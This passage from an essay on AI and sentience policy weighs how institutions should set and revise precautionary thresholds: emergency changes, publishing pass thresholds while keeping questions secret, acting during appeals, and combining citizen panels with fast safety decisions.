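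An emergency power to change the threshold is reasonable for cases where everyone learns between reviews that it was badly wrong. When misses are the worse error, the institution should be able to use that power more easily to add protection than to remove it. For AI, Birch wants regulation to "run ahead" of what current systems warrant, taking credible future developments into account. This makes frequent revision less necessary but produces more false positives in the meantime.

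Publishing the rule lets people plan, comply and appeal, but it also lets them see what to fake, a problem studied in work on strategic classification. The best compromise is usually to publish the passing threshold and keep the questions secret. This works for a benchmark of software flaws, but much less well for a published list of signs of sentience.

Appeals slow down action, so an institution should act while an appeal is pending if it can undo the action later. A company should keep its classifiers running while it contests the finding that its model needs them, because it can turn them off if it wins. Surgeons should wait before amputating a leg, because they can't undo the amputation.

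Democratic panels and fast decisions are also hard to combine. OpenAI's further testing of Astra took less than a month, which is hardly enough time to recruit 150 citizens and consult on a shortlist. A panel could decide in advance which safeguards should follow which results, and leave testers to determine which result a model has produced. But its members would have to judge safeguards for models that don't exist yet, and some of their choices would fit those models badly.
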